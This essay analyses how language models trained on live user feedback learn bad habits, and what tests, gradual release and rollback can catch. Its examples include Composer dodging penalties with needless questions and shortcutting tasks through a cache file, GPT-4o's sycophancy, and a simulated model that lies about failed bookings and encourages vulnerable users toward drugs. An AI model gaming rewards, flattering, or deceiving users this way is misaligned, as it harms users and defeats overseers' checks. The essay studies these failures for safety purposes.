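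In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead. This problem was subtler than the first because clarifying questions are often useful, such as when a developer's request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. The company noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

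If such a rule used Tab's numbers, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would score −0.05 on average and a question would score 0, so the model would ask. Holding back an edit makes sense for autocomplete, where showing nothing does the user little harm, but a programming assistant that only asks questions is useless. A penalty of 0.1 for each question would lower the threshold for editing from a 25% chance of acceptance to 15%. Jackson and colleagues do not give their new formula, which also had to allow useful questions.

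An insurer's assistant could learn a similar habit. If it lost points for promises but none for handovers, it might pass every claim to staff. The insurer would notice quickly because its staff would be overwhelmed. The assistant would also avoid the penalty if it made a promise that nobody reported, but the insurer would get no such warning, because staff would have no extra work and no customer would complain.

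### Users as a check on cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring gets a higher score, but developers using the model have work to finish and notice when it isn't done. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", they write, which the company can use to improve the training.

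There is good evidence that simulations have this weakness. Cassano says models can sometimes tell that an environment is simulated, and behave differently when they do. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor found such shortcuts with automated monitoring tools.

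The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. Even a reward that does so can conflict with a deployer's norms. Suppose a company requires a security check before any change to its payment system, and Composer gets a developer's change working by switching the check off. A developer in a hurry may keep the edit and send no complaint. The breach would then improve two of the three measures in the A/B test.

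### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other rewards in training, though unlike Cursor it had not updated the model every few hours.

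OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

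Changes to a reward that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. If either signal is added alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.1, but if both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training favours flattery. This can happen because the preference for frankness is only one term in a weighted sum, as the norm is in Balakrishnan and colleagues' method.

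None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its offline evaluations generally looked good. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

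The A/B test could not serve as an independent check because it used the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. An insurer would make the same mistake if it trained a model on customer satisfaction and then used customer satisfaction to test a new version.

OpenAI now says that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the A/B results are good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could help the insurer too, because a customer's opinion of a promise changes when the claim fails. But it would help only with customers who make a claim, and only after they have relied on the promise.

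### Manipulation in simulated conversations

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported more extreme behaviour in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

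One of the four test settings closely resembles the insurer's problem. The model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked for more information, an evasion much like Composer's clarifying questions.

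In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and their background details hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users and to advise the others properly. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable users. Similarly, if an insurer's assistant made prohibited promises only to customers who sounded desperate, its average breach rate could be low even though those customers were at high risk.

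The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

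These settings were deliberately difficult. The first experiments assumed that every user rewarded harmful behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call one of the settings unrealistic. The GPT-4o update later confirmed a milder version of the concern in a real product. Ratings probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, and the results of the existing tests looked good. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's tests also rewarded failures they couldn't see.

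### Protection that starts after release

The main safeguards in these products are tests, gradual release, monitoring and rollback, but none of them sets a limit on harm in advance. Conservative bandits and formally safe fine-tuning check each step before taking it, whereas Cursor's process updates the model first and then checks for problems.

The test before release comes closest to a formal guarantee, because it can stop a bad version before any customer sees it. Its protection depends on the size of the test and what it measures. As with the router's options, the insurer needs 3,000 replies without a breach to rule out a breach rate of 0.1%. With a new version every five hours, or 144 a month, it would have to judge 432,000 replies a month, about 43 for each real conversation. At a minute per reply, that would take 7,200 hours, so in practice a language model would judge them, and it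 could repeat its own mistakes in every test.

Small declines can also accumulate. If each version only has to match the one before it, and the test misses any decline smaller than 0.1 percentage points, 144 releases could lower the share of acceptable replies by 14 points without failing a test. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline, as conservative bandits do, would expose the decline.

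Gradual release puts fewer customers at risk at any one time. Suppose an update raises the insurer's breach rate to 1%. Giving it to 5% of customers for a month causes about five breaches instead of 100. But at a reporting rate of 2%, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports any of the five, and the insurer may then release the update to everyone. On average, the first breach to be reported is the 50th. Gradual release slows the breaches but doesn't change that average.

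The trial helps much more if staff read its conversations. Five per cent of a month's traffic is 500 conversations, which take about eight hours to read at a minute each. If 1% of conversations contain a breach, staff who recognise every breach have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The trial then works as a test on real questions, though some customers have already received the promises.

Rollback limits how long a known problem lasts. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the effects, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about a day. If an insurer reacted as quickly, the updated model would handle about 1,300 conversations and, at a 1% breach rate, make 13 promises. The insurer would probably be slower, because at a reporting rate of 2% the first report would take about 15 days to arrive. Restoring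 the old model doesn't cancel the promises, so staff would have to find those customers and correct what the assistant had told them.

Even so, companies can use these safeguards on large models, which is an advantage over the formal methods. ZO-LBPG's guarantee was unattainable even with eight adjustable parameters, while Cursor updates every weight in Composer several times a day. Finding problems afterwards is often good enough for a bad code suggestion that a developer can delete, but not for advice to cancel flood cover.

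### Fitting a model to one organisation

Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, because a model trained live learns from whoever uses it. Cursor's later posts do not report such a version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* focuses on harder simulated tasks and new training methods. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model built with SpaceX's AI division and trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. But Cursor deliberately made that model broader, covering science, finance and law as well as programming.

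One of the closest published cases is *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a code-completion model on the work of developers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system uses whatever code is now between those two parts as the correct answer. A language model trims this to the length of a useful suggestion. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

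Final code is a richer signal than an acceptance because it contains the right answer even when the developer ignored the suggestion. The system can therefore learn what a developer wanted without guessing it first, which avoids part of the apple tasting problem. The trained model also did well with users outside the company, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that it learned general programming logic. That is good for a commercial product, but it doesn't show that the model learned Tencent's own rules. Like the writing assistants that Misra and colleagues studied, Echo relies on users who correct the output. The insurer's staff might do that, but its customers wouldn't.

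Data volume is another obstacle for a single organisation. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens. If an average conversation contains 2,000 tokens, the insurer produces 20 million a month and would take more than four years to collect the first billion. The insurer would need a method that learns more from each correction.

Composer 2.5 uses one such method in simulated training. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities without the hint, at that step only. The insurer could do the same by inserting a compliance officer's remark, such as "describe the clause, but don't predict the outcome", just before the offending sentence. This would correct the sentence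 without penalising the rest of a good reply.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the customer's next message in a similar way. The method compares the model's original behaviour with what the model would have done after reading that message. Training on logged conversations improved performance on standard benchmarks without degrading other abilities. But a customer who replies "great, I'll order the new kitchen" gives the model no reason to withdraw a promise, so the insurer would still need its own staff's remarks.

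A correction can also change replies it shouldn't affect. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may justify several changes, each suited to different conditions, or no lasting change. If an officer's correction about a burnt-down house also changed replies about lost phones, the assistant could become needlessly evasive about phones.

Frequent updates also work poorly when feedback is slow. Developers usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, while the version that made them is still in use or has only just been replaced. If an insurer's customer discovers a false promise three months later, a model updated every five hours will have been replaced about 430 times. Staff would first have to check whether the current version still makes that promise, and rolling back to the previous version might not remove it.
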